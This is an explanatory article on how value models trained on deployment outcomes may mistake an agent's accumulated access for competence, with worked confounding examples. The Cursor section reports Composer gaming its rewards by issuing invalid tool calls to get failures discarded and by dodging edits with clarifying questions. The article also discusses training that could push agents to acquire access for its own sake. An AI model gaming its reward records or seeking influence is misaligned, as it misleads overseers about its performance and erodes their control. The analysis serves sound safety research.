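# Confounding between competence and acquired influence in value models trained on deployment outcomes

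## What a value model predicts, and why influence is hard for it to judge

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding outcomes rather than by showing it correct answers, as supervised training does. Many of its methods train both a policy, which chooses actions, and a value model, or critic, which predicts how much reward will follow from the policy's current situation. The training procedure uses these predictions to decide which actions to encourage.

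Developers can collect outcomes from AI systems doing real work, such as repairing software or answering customer requests. Systems that are good at the work succeed more often, and operators also tend to give them wider permissions, bigger budgets and longer runs without supervision. A value model trained on these records may therefore predict high reward wherever an agent has a lot of access, even where the access contributed nothing. If the policy then learned from those predictions, training could encourage agents to acquire access for its own sake. Whether this happens depends on details of the records, the value model and the policy update.

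### States, returns and the value function

At each step the policy receives a state, meaning the information available to it at that moment, and picks an action. For a language model the state is the text so far, including any replies from tools. The action is usually the next token (a word or piece of a word), though some methods treat a whole turn as one action. Rewards arrive along the way or at the end. The return from time t is the total of the rewards that follow, with later ones possibly shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

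G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The value function is the average return from a given state when a given policy π carries on from there:

V^π(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s]

Many language-model tasks give a single reward at the end, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Start Classifying* (2026), a paper on critic training, points out that the best possible prediction is then the probability of eventual success. A value of 0.7 for a half-finished software repair means that if this policy continues from this point, it gets the repair right seven times in ten.

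A value depends on which policy will finish the task, whereas a finished answer can be graded without knowing who wrote it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. It had GPT-5, a far more general model than any ordinary critic, estimate from a partial solution the chance that an 8-billion-parameter model would solve a mathematics problem. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164 when the prompt did not describe the solver. It fell to 0.129 when the prompt gave the solver's size and average success rate and instructed GPT-5 to infer its capabilities from the partial solution. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the solver's actual outcomes, with the same description in its prompt, reached 0.051. Predicting value well therefore depends partly on knowing how capable the policy is, and training will favor any clue to capability in the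 state, which could include an agent's level of access.

### Fitting the critic

The two basic ways to fit a critic differ in their target. The Monte Carlo method waits until the task is over, takes the return G that followed as the target, and adjusts the critic's prediction V(s) to reduce the squared error (V(s) − G)². The average squared error is smallest when the critic predicts the mean return over all records with identical critic inputs. This calculation does not depend on why those records turned out well.

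Bootstrapping replaces most of the observed return with the critic's own prediction for the next state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the update as

V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + η·[r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)]

where η is the learning rate. The critic can learn from a single step without waiting for the end, and its targets are less noisy. The price is that errors travel backward. Suppose a critic overrates the state in which an agent has just received administrator rights. A Monte Carlo target for the preceding state contains whatever really happened afterward, while a bootstrapped target contains the overestimate. Most practical methods mix the two, with a setting λ that runs from pure one-step bootstrapping at 0 to observed returns at 1.

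A critic can be given information that the policy doesn't receive. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave critics extra information such as a reference solution, or other attempts at the same problem with their rewards. In all four experiments, training with these critics produced better policies than training with an ordinary critic. The developer therefore chooses how much information a critic gets about an agent's competence and access.

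The advantage of an action is how much better things go after it than they go on average for this policy in this state. The simplest estimate is G − V(s). A policy update raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with negative advantage, with larger changes for larger advantages in either direction. If the value model predicts 0.7, a success has an estimated advantage of +0.3 and a failure −0.7. If the true chance of success is only 0.5, these should be +0.5 and −0.5, so the overestimate makes the update reinforce successes too weakly and discourage failures too strongly. Overestimating a state's value therefore lowers the estimated advantage of any action the policy takes there. Under bootstrapping, it also raises the estimated advantage of the action that led to the state, and this second effect is the worrying one when the state is one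 of high access.

### Critics in language-model training

Early systems for training language models on human feedback mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that relies on a critic. The critic is typically a full-sized language model, so it doubles the memory that training needs, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average, so it needs no critic. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) recount in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

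Researchers have since returned to using critics. Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally led when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. For agents working in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512 attempts, and the methods tied at 2,048. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports that a carefully designed critic with one response per prompt matched or beat group-based training on mathematics and on tasks graded with a rubric. Shan and colleagues used a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. The resulting policy averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 50.2% for GRPO and 50.4% for PPO with a conventional critic. This modest gain took about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard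 PPO.

Deployment gives a different reason to use critics, one that matters more here. A group average requires several attempts at the same task from the same starting point, but a customer's request usually comes once. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for its critic-based method, which was used in training the open model GLM-5.2. The paper also simulates online learning with a writing task in which the rewarded style changed twice without notice. The critic-based method recovered faster after each change than a version that compared each reward with the average of the last 128 rewards.

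*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests when a critic's predictions change during a long task. Across 2,048 attempts by a search agent, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions in the median attempt. The predictions shifted mainly after the environment replied to the agent. Being granted a new permission is one such reply, so it might shift the predictions too. This is an extrapolation, because all of these experiments used benchmark or simulated tasks in which an agent's access did not depend on its past record.

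### Competence and influence

Competence here means how likely a policy is to do a task well with its access and standing held fixed. An evaluator can measure it by running every policy on the same tasks, in the same test environment, with the same permissions, budget and time limit, and counting the successes. Each trained checkpoint of a model counts as a separate policy because competence may differ between checkpoints.

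A single success rate is a simplification, because a policy may be good at one kind of task and poor at another. The value model in *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead receives a list of past tasks, with the policy's success or failure on each, and predicts whether the policy will succeed on a new one. *V0* also reports that when policies differ in strength, a value model can reduce its training error by learning which policies are strong and ignoring the task. To counter this, it adds a loss that compares tasks only within one policy's record. A critic that relied on an agent's access would be taking a similar but less direct shortcut, because it would use a sign of the policy's strength in place of the strength itself.

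Influence means the trust and access that a system has acquired. Operators can read several measures of it from their own logs:

- permission scope, such as the number of systems the agent may change and not merely read
- the amount it may spend without approval
- the time it runs between one human check and the next
- the share of incoming tasks that the operator routes to it

These need not rise together, so a study of influence has to say which one it means. What they have in common is that they describe the agent's situation. An operator can revoke a permission in a minute and leave the policy exactly as it was. (Some writing on AI safety uses "influence" for the sway that a pattern inside a model has over the model's behavior, which is a different thing.)

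### Why influence and reward go together

Suppose the records show that agents with high influence earn more reward. There are at least four explanations, and several may hold at once.

Influence may cause success. An agent that can run the test suite will fix more bugs than one that has to guess. In this case, a critic that assigns higher value to having access is correct, and a training method that removed this preference would make the agent worse.

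Success may instead lead to influence, as when an operator widens an agent's permissions after a good month. Timing limits how far this can mislead a critic, because the return counts only reward that comes after the state, and later reward cannot have caused earlier access. A log that records only the final permission level and total reward for each deployment removes this protection, because it doesn't show which came first.

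Alternatively, competence may cause both influence and success. Competent policies do better on the next task, and they also have the track record or test scores that led someone to trust them. Sometimes the system is designed this way. Zhang and colleagues also use their value model as a router, which sends each request to a model based on predicted success and cost, so competence directly affects how much work a model receives. A common cause like this is called a confounder, and it makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other. Task difficulty could also be a confounder, since operators may allow more autonomy on easy tasks.

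Finally, the records may be a skewed sample. If a company stores every case handled by its trusted agents but stores cases from restricted agents only when someone complains, the restricted agents will look worse than they are. A different storage rule could hide a real benefit of access.

A causal graph can show these possibilities together. Arrows run from competence to reward and from competence to influence, the second mostly through earlier successes. Influence and reward both have arrows to a fourth node, which represents whether the case enters the records. The disputed arrow runs from influence to reward. Its strength is the causal effect of influence, meaning how much reward would change if someone set influence to another level and left everything else alone. The confounded association is the part of the observed link between influence and reward that comes from competence or another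 common cause.

### Seeing and setting

The most important distinction is between observing that an agent has high influence and setting its influence high. An agent's administrator rights are evidence about the agent, because somebody presumably had a reason to grant them, unless the agent was picked at random to receive them.

Write i for the level of influence and c for competence, and suppose for simplicity that competence is the only common cause and that every case enters the records. Then

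seeing: E[G | i] = Σ_c E[G | i, c] · P(c | i)

setting: E[G | do(i)] = Σ_c E[G | i, c] · P(c)

where "do" marks an intervention. The two lines differ only in their weights. Seeing averages over the policies that actually have influence i, and among high-influence records those are disproportionately the strong ones. Setting averages over all policies in their usual proportions. If influence does nothing, E[G | i, c] is the same at every level of i, and the second line gives the same answer for high and low influence. The first line still gives a higher answer for high influence.

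*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI behavior, gives an example of the same gap. Passing test cases raises both the reward that training uses and the copy of that reward in a log file, so the two correlate closely. But an agent that edits the log file raises the copy without changing its training reward.

When a critic's inputs show influence but not competence, ordinary fitting makes it estimate the first of the two lines. This estimate is valid as a forecast, because high-influence agents in the records did earn more. It becomes a mistake when the training procedure uses it to compare states with more and less influence for a single policy, whose competence does not change with its permissions. Competence can therefore confound the critic only if competence varies across the training records, as it normally does in pooled data,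 meaning records from several policies of different competence. With records from one fixed policy, only other common causes, such as task difficulty, remain.

Two questions remain. The first is whether a critic trained on deployment records learns the confounded association, given that the rest of its input may reveal competence more directly than influence does. The second is whether this kind of error in the critic changes the policy's behavior or cancels out of the update.

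## How deployment records come to link influence with competence

How a developer collects deployment records and how people decide what to let an agent do determine whether competence varies across the records and whether access increases with competence.

### Cursor's training loop

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, trains its coding model Composer on the work the model does for customers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the procedure. Each cycle collects billions of tokens of user interaction with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses to Composer's actions into rewards and updates the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, and feedback on a suggested edit arrives within an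 hour.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that the checkpoint being trained is also the one that produced the records. The standard formula for a policy update applies to actions sampled from the current policy, and after one update the old samples come from a different policy. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor handled this for an earlier model that suggests a programmer's next edit, deploying a new checkpoint and gathering fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. Fast cycles also limit confounding, because records from a single checkpoint contain no differences in competence between checkpoints.

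According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on reward design for coding agents, developers still use user feedback largely offline, extracting it from old interaction logs for a later round of training. A single log can easily cover several model checkpoints.

Those checkpoints may differ in how well they work. Cursor improved Composer 1.5 through A/B tests, which normally assign users to versions at random. Agent edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. If assignment was random, differences in users' skill are unlikely to explain these gains. The tests varied the model but not its access, so they don't measure the effect of access.

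Jackson and colleagues also report two cases in which Composer exploited the way Cursor recorded rewards. In one, Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and half of its 40 failures are discarded. The log then contains 60 successes in 80 tasks, or 75%. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

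In the other case, part of the reward came from Composer's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it got no penalty for code it had not written. Its editing rate fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward function. In both cases the policy affected which of its failures reached the records. A recorded success rate can therefore differ from competence even before access is taken into account.

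Neither of these posts mentions a value model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated training that compares several attempts at the same prompt. Cursor's loop is good evidence about how deployment data arise, but not a known case of a value model overrating influence.

### How agents gain access

Software can automatically grant access based on past success. In 2022, Parth Thakkar analyzed GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain recount, Copilot scored each possible suggestion using 11 features, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Their best guess is that the score predicted acceptance. If so, accepting one suggestion presumably made the next one more likely to appear.

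For agents that carry out longer tasks, people make more of these decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking each time, in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

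Trust in the agent seems to grow with use. But the study does not show that better agents receive more trust, because users gain experience at the same time. Someone with 750 sessions has had time to learn the tool and change its default settings, which required manual approval. They may also bring harder tasks, which Anthropic suggests may explain the extra interruptions. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

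One of the study's findings counts against a tight link between a model's competence and its autonomy. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas Anthropic would expect sharp jumps if capability alone were responsible. This is probably because people trust the product more than any particular checkpoint. A user's permission settings carry over when a new checkpoint replaces an old one, so the new checkpoint starts with the access users gave its predecessors. Within a five-hour window, access would then depend much more on the user than on the model.

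Competence and autonomy may both rise over several months. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In a log that pooled those months, sessions with fewer interventions would succeed more often, whether or not leaving the agent alone helped. This link also arises partly because people have less reason to intervene in a session that is going well.

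Product settings also affect how much autonomy an agent has. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several subscription plans have started in auto mode since August 14, 2026, with an automated classifier reviewing actions in place of the user. Autonomy in later records therefore depends partly on the date and the subscription plan. Users had already been approving 97% of permission prompts, so a single approval was weak evidence of the agent's quality.

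The same announcement says that auto mode users in team and enterprise accounts ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Greater autonomy may well have caused some of this difference, because the agent spends less time waiting for approval. But more productive teams may also have adopted the feature sooner, and the announcement does not explain how Anthropic compared the groups.

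### The user's skill as a common cause

The person giving the instructions can affect both autonomy and success, even if the model never changes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script has to enforce.

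Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success if Claude rated the task successful and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. The rates compare sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and broad type of user.

Skilled users also got more work out of each instruction. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions by the agent, and a typical expert prompt to about 12. The number of actions between prompts is a rough measure of influence because it reflects how much the agent does before a person steers it again. Part of the difference comes from the tasks and models. With these and other factors controlled for, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice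 to expert, that compounds to about 41%, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

So user skill is a plausible second confounder, and it could operate even in Cursor's nearly on-policy data. The evidence is weakened, though, because the expertise rating and the judgment of success come from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise is whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. A session that goes well might therefore make its user look more expert than they are.

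Task difficulty can make autonomy look better or worse than it is, depending on whether people reserve autonomy for easy work or allow it on complex work because supervising each step is impractical. In Anthropic's autonomy study, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. If complex tasks fail more often, the success rate of less supervised agents will understate any benefit of autonomy.

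### A worked example

A simple invented case shows how large the confounded association can become. Two policies each produce half of a company's records. The strong policy succeeds at 80% of its tasks and the weak one at 40%. The strong policy has broad access in 80% of its tasks and the weak policy in 20%. Access has no effect on success. For 1,000 tasks, the records look like this:

| Policy | Access | Tasks | Successes | Success rate |
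|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong | Broad | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Strong | Narrow | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Weak | Broad | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Weak | Narrow | 400 | 160 | 40% |

Of the 500 tasks with broad access, 360 (72%) succeeded, compared with 240 (48%) of the 500 with narrow access. The success rate in the pooled records is 24 points higher with broad access, yet neither policy does any better with it. The overall success rate would be 60% whether the company gave every agent broad access or gave every agent narrow access.

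The omitted-variable formula from statistics gives the same result. Let x be 1 for broad access and 0 for narrow, and let c be 1 for the strong policy and 0 for the weak one. Write τ for the true effect of access on the probability of success, and β for the difference in success between the policies at a given level of access. Comparing success rates by access alone, without regard to the policy, gives

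gap = τ + β · Cov(x, c) / Var(x)

The covariance, Cov(x, c), measures how far access and competence go together. It equals the share of records with both broad access and the strong policy, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated: 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15. The variance of access, Var(x), is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. With τ = 0 and β = 0.4, the gap is

0.4 × 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.24

The ratio 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6 is the difference between the strong policy's share of the broad-access records (80%) and its share of the narrow-access records (20%). The confounded association is this difference multiplied by the difference in competence. Collecting more records by the same process would only make the estimate of this 24-point association more precise.

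Now suppose that broad access raises the success rate of both policies by 5 percentage points. With broad access the strong policy succeeds 85% of the time and the weak one 45%, so the success rate among broad-access records is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 45% = 77%. The rate with narrow access stays at 48%. The gap is now 29 points, of which 5 are the causal effect of influence and 24 are confounding. A critic that assigned no value to broad access would underestimate its effect by 5 points, while one that assigned it the full 29 points would overestimate it by 24.

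Access can correlate with competence even if nobody measures competence directly. Suppose the operator gives each newly deployed agent three trial tasks, then grants broad access to agents that complete at least two and narrow access to the rest. The strong policy earns broad access 90% of the time and the weak one 35%. Even if access has no effect on later tasks, the records will show agents with broad access succeeding on those tasks about 23 percentage points more often than agents with narrow access, almost the same gap as before.

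A product default weakens the link between influence and competence but doesn't remove it. Suppose the software grants broad access in a random half of all tasks, whichever policy is running, and the operator decides the other half as in the original example. The strong policy then has broad access in 90% of tasks and the weak one in 60%, and the 24-point gap in the original example falls to 16. Randomized tests of access also make assignments without regard to the policy, but they assign both levels of access by chance.

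### Where differences in competence come from

Successive checkpoints are the most obvious source. Over a short period the effect should be small. If two checkpoints differ by 2 percentage points and access follows competence as closely as in the example, the confounded gap is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. The gap could be much larger in a log that covers a year of rapid improvement, if access also grew during that year.

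Models in the same log can differ far more. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Developers merged 82.6% of the requests from OpenAI's Codex, 53.8% from Cognition's Devin, and 43.0% from Copilot. The difference between Codex and Copilot is close to the 40 points in the example, but these data provide no way to check the pattern of access that the example assumes.

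Merge rates are also an imperfect measure of competence. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that the agents received different mixes of work. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's tasks, a larger share than for the other agents. The rates also change over time. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports higher merge rates in the fourth quarter than in the first for Claude, Copilot and Devin, while Codex and Cursor had their lowest rates in the fourth. Half of Codex's resolved requests were decided within an hour, while the median for Copilot was 13 hours, so a developer who closed the log after a few hours would lose more of Copilot's outcomes than of Codex's.

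A single policy can also be better in some domains than in others. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* reports that reviewers accepted 88.6% of Codex's routine maintenance changes but only 59.6% of its changes to tests. Suppose a company gave Codex equal numbers of maintenance and testing tasks, with broad access in 80% of the maintenance tasks and 20% of the testing tasks. By the same formula, the success rate would be about 17 percentage points higher with broad access, even if access had no effect on success and the log contained no other model.

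Some tasks are easier whichever agent does them. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that, across all the agents, developers merged 84% of documentation changes, compared with 71% of pull requests overall. Skilled users also make success more likely. Neither is a difference in the policy's competence, but access and success will still be correlated if people grant more access on easy tasks, or if skilled users grant more than novices do.

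Finally, the chance of success changes as a task progresses. Claude Code can present a plan for the user's approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Approval of a plan is therefore evidence that the attempt is going well, and users may also give the agent more freedom after approving one. Two attempts by the same policy at the same task could then differ in both their access and their chance of success because one began with a better plan. A critic should predict more reward after a good plan, but it should not attribute the increase to the permission that came with it.

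Training methods can remove some of these differences. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), the agent makes several further attempts at a user's task, each in a copy of the original workspace. It scores them against a rubric based on the user's feedback and compares the scores. The attempts share the same policy, task and user, so these can't explain differences in their scores, but progress can still differ once the attempts are under way.

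If a single policy has the same chance of success on every task, with every user and at every stage, β is zero and the confounded gap disappears, no matter how unevenly people grant access.

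## What a value model learns from those records

In the worked example, tasks with broad access succeeded 24 percentage points more often than tasks with narrow access, even though access had no effect on success. Whether a critic trained on those records learns this gap depends largely on what else its input contains.

### When a prediction is also a causal estimate

If the critic's input identifies both the policy and its level of access, the best prediction for each combination is the success rate in the matching row of the records. That rate is 80% for the strong policy and 40% for the weak one, at either level of access, so changing only the access correctly leaves the prediction unchanged. If the input omits the policy, the best predictions are 72% for broad access and 48% for narrow access. Changing the access now changes the prediction by 24 points, because access is a proxy for the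 missing information about competence.

More generally, write u for the other common causes of influence and later reward, such as task difficulty and the user's skill. If the input contains i, c and u, then

E[G | i, c, u] = E[G | do(i), c, u]

The critic then makes the same prediction whether influence i is observed or set, provided that the records cover each kind of policy at each level of influence. If the strong policy always had broad access and the weak one never did, the critic would have no example of a strong policy with narrow access, and its prediction for that case would be a guess.

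An ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the errors of the critic that lacks the policy's name. Tasks it rates at 72% succeed 72% of the time, and tasks it rates at 48% succeed 48% of the time. The errors appear only when each policy is checked separately. The critic predicts an average success rate of about 67% for the strong policy's tasks, which succeed 80% of the time, and about 53% for the weak policy's tasks, which succeed 40% of the time.

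Most real critics fall in between, because a transcript contains clues to competence. Suppose a clue in the example's transcript identifies the policy correctly 90% of the time, regardless of the policy's access. Among tasks with the same clue, the best prediction is still about 11 points higher for broad access than for narrow access. If the clue is right 99% of the time, the difference falls to 1.5 points. So the critic has to identify the policy very reliably before broad access stops raising its predictions.

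Hidden competence can also make a critic undervalue access. If broad access speeds up the work, an agent that has got equally far with narrow access is probably more competent. When a critic compares agents at the same stage of a task, the later results of those with narrow access would therefore be better than their access alone would predict.

Early in a task, the text may reveal almost nothing about competence. Zhang and colleagues describe a problem about complex numbers that a 4-billion-parameter model solved and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did not. Both models began with essentially the same correct derivation, which showed that part of the solution lies on a circle. The larger model then used a short geometric argument to find the nearest point on the circle, while the smaller one switched to trigonometry and made mistakes. Just before they diverged, the text was the same, but the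 value was close to 1 for the larger model and close to 0 for the smaller one. This is one hand-picked case, and long agent transcripts probably reveal more. But if the system prompt had also listed each model's permissions, a critic could have used them to tell the models apart.

If the records contain no information about competence, more data cannot solve the problem. Two hypothetical companies might keep logs that record only access and success. The first has the two policies of the worked example, and access has no effect on success. The second has a single policy, and broad access raises its success rate from 48% to 72%. Their logs look identical, but giving every agent broad access would produce 60% success at the first company and 72% at the second. Any estimation method returns the same number for both, so it must be wrong by at least 6 points for one of them. *Offline Policy Evaluation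 and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) proves a general result of this kind for reinforcement learning by constructing two environments that generate identical records but differ in the true value of a new policy. Any estimator must be off by at least half that difference in one of them.

### How a policy's own habits create false clues

The arithmetic above concerns the best possible prediction. Neural networks can also learn to rely on a stand-in even when the information they need is in the input. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how this happens in reinforcement learning and calls the cause policy confounding.

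Their definition concerns a state representation Φ, which keeps some of the variables in the state and drops the rest, as a network does when it learns to ignore part of its input. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s_t), a_t) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s_t)), a_t)

or if the same mismatch occurs in the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward when the policy's own behavior has led to a state with these retained variables. On the right, someone sets the retained variables directly, and the dropped ones may take any value, including values that the policy would never encounter in that position.

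The paper's main example is a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent starts at one end and receives a green or purple signal, which is visible only there. It has to reach the goal of the same color at the other end. The reward is +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. The agent can remember earlier observations, so it has everything it needs to solve the task.

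At first, the agent needs the signal to choose the right goal. Once trained, it always moves up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows a separate path to each goal. The network can then infer the signal from the agent's location, so it can ignore the signal itself after the first move without losing any reward. Under this policy, the reward for standing on the green goal is always +1. But if someone put the agent on the green goal without regard to the signal, the reward could be +1 or −1.

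Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in the ordinary maze and tested them in a version with a patch of ice in the middle, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. After slipping, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal. To find out why, the researchers swapped the signal in the network's input and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap had almost no effect anywhere. After 10,000 steps it had a large effect at the far end of the upper path, so the network had learned to use the signal where the agent has to choose a goal. By 100,000 steps that effect had disappeared, and the signal mattered only at the start.

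The team built two more mazes. In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key near the start and open a door at the far end, but its current observation doesn't show whether it has the key. The test starts the agent close to the door without the key. In Diversion, the observation gives the agent's row and column, so nothing is hidden. But the best route never leaves the top row, so the network can learn to ignore the row. The test blocks this route with a diversion sign.

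Suau and colleagues compared PPO with DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action. DQN trains on a replay buffer, a store of past steps, including those taken by earlier versions of the policy, while PPO trains only on recent steps by the current policy. The results, averaged over ten runs, were similar in all three mazes. PPO's reward in the altered maze rose at first, then fell once the policy had settled on one route. DQN still performed optimally in both the original and the altered mazes long after its policy had converged.

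PPO and DQN differ in many ways, so this comparison alone does not show that the mixture of policies made the difference. The researchers also varied the size of DQN's buffer, which is a cleaner test. DQN kept performing well in the icy maze when the buffer held the last 100,000 steps. Its performance there declined when the buffer held only the last 10,000, because the recent, nearly identical routes had replaced the varied early ones. The smaller buffer also harmed performance in the other two mazes.

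Randomness helped in some cases. PPO's performance on the ice no longer declined when a random action replaced its chosen action 20% of the time. DQN with the small buffer also coped when it kept taking a random action 10% of the time, instead of reducing exploration to zero after 20,000 steps as in the original setup. Added randomness helped in Diversion too, but not in Key2Door, probably because an agent that always starts beside the key almost always picks it up before reaching the door, however randomly it moves.

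These experiments show that a network can discard necessary information when its own policy makes that information redundant. They are less direct evidence about critics, because the PPO tests measured the policy's rewards and action probabilities, not its value model's predictions. Suau and colleagues also say they designed the mazes to illustrate the idea, and they leave open how much policy confounding matters in realistic settings.

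### Why mixing policies can help or harm

Suau and colleagues recommend training on data from a wider mix of policies, which weakens false clues that come from the habits of a single policy. But in deployment records, if the policies differ in competence and the better ones have more access, mixing them creates the link between access and success. Their paper does not discuss this problem, which follows from the reasoning about pooled data.

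In the maze, every visit to the green goal by the fully trained policy follows a green signal. If half of the visits in the training data came from an early policy that chose paths at random, only 75% would follow a green signal, so using the signal would improve the network's predictions. In the worked example, adding the weak policy's records to the strong policy's creates the 24-point gap.

DQN's replay buffer also held steps from both clumsy early versions of the policy and expert late ones. DQN probably avoided this problem for two reasons. First, nothing in the mazes gave better versions of the policy more access, so the network had no sign of competence to learn from. Second, DQN bootstraps from its own estimate for the best next action, so an early policy's later blunders do not lower the estimated values of the states it passed through, whereas a critic trained on observed returns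 counts those blunders in full.

Training only on data from the latest checkpoint would remove differences in competence between checkpoints, but it would bring back the narrow data that caused trouble for PPO. However, *Breaking Habits* (2025) argues that the advantage function helps break spurious correlations that the policy introduces. Another option is to keep the mixture of checkpoints and add to the critic's input a label for the policy that produced each record.

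### Giving the value model a record of competence

*V0* takes this approach, describing each policy by its results on 256 past tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained it on records from three language models of 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, saving about 247 checkpoints of each during training. *V0* shows what a value model gains from knowing a policy's competence, and why that knowledge can lead the model to ignore everything else. It can't show how a critic reacts when an agent gains access partway through a task, because it predicts from the initial prompt, before the policy has done anything.

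Write Y for success or failure, X for the task and C for the policy's record. The information that the task and the record together give about success splits into two parts:

I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C)

I(Y; C) measures how much information about success, Y, we get from the record, C, alone. I(Y; X | C) measures how much more we get from the particular task, X, once we know the record. Zhang and colleagues call the information from the record a shortcut.

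In the worked example, knowing the policy provides about 0.125 bits of information about whether a task will succeed. Knowing only the level of access provides about 0.044 bits, roughly a third as much. Once the policy is known, access provides no further information.

The paper proves that the shortcut reduces training loss. Let μ(C) be the success rate of the policy with record C. If μ(C) varies at all, a model that predicts μ(C) for every task has a lower cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of error for predicted probabilities, than a model that always predicts the overall average. This is because uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome, measured by entropy, is greatest at 50% and falls more and more steeply on either side, so the average uncertainty across a strong and a weak policy is lower than the uncertainty at their average success rate.

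The theorem doesn't show that training stops there, since a model that uses both the record and the task would do better. Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient descent learns the record's part first because that part is simpler, which is plausible but not proved.

Their remedy, a ranking loss, takes two tasks from the same policy's record, one that the policy solved (i) and one that it failed (j), and penalizes the model unless it scores the solved one higher:

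L_rank = −log σ(s(x_i, C) − s(x_j, C))

Here s is the model's score before it is converted to a probability, and σ is the function that converts it. Suppose the model adds a bonus b(C) to its score for every task by a strong policy. The bonus is in both scores, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves the loss and its gradient unchanged. The ranking loss therefore doesn't train the model to identify which policy is strong. Because *V0* also needs accurate probabilities, it weights this loss at 25% and cross-entropy at 75%.

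The same subtraction would help with access, at least in the worked example. The strong policy has broad access in 80% of both its successes and its failures, and the weak policy has it in 20% of both, so comparing successes with failures within either policy gives no reason to score broad access higher. But the subtraction would not remove confounding by task difficulty. If an operator grants broad access mainly for easy tasks, a policy will have broad access more often in its successes than in its failures, and the ranking loss will train the value model to score broad access higher.

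Zhang and colleagues compared *V0* with a standard value model, built on the same architecture as the policy and retrained after each policy update. They first measured the chance that each model scores a task the policy usually solves above one it usually fails, where guessing gives 0.5. On questions that never appeared in training, the standard model scored between 0.51 and 0.56 for the three language models, and *V0* between 0.69 and 0.71. They also measured how often each model correctly picked the better of two checkpoints that differed on the same question. The standard model was right 30–51% of the time and *V0* 80–90%. When questions could recur from earlier training steps, the standard model almost matched *V0* at ranking tasks (0.83–0.90 against 0.88–0.91) but remained much worse at comparing checkpoints.

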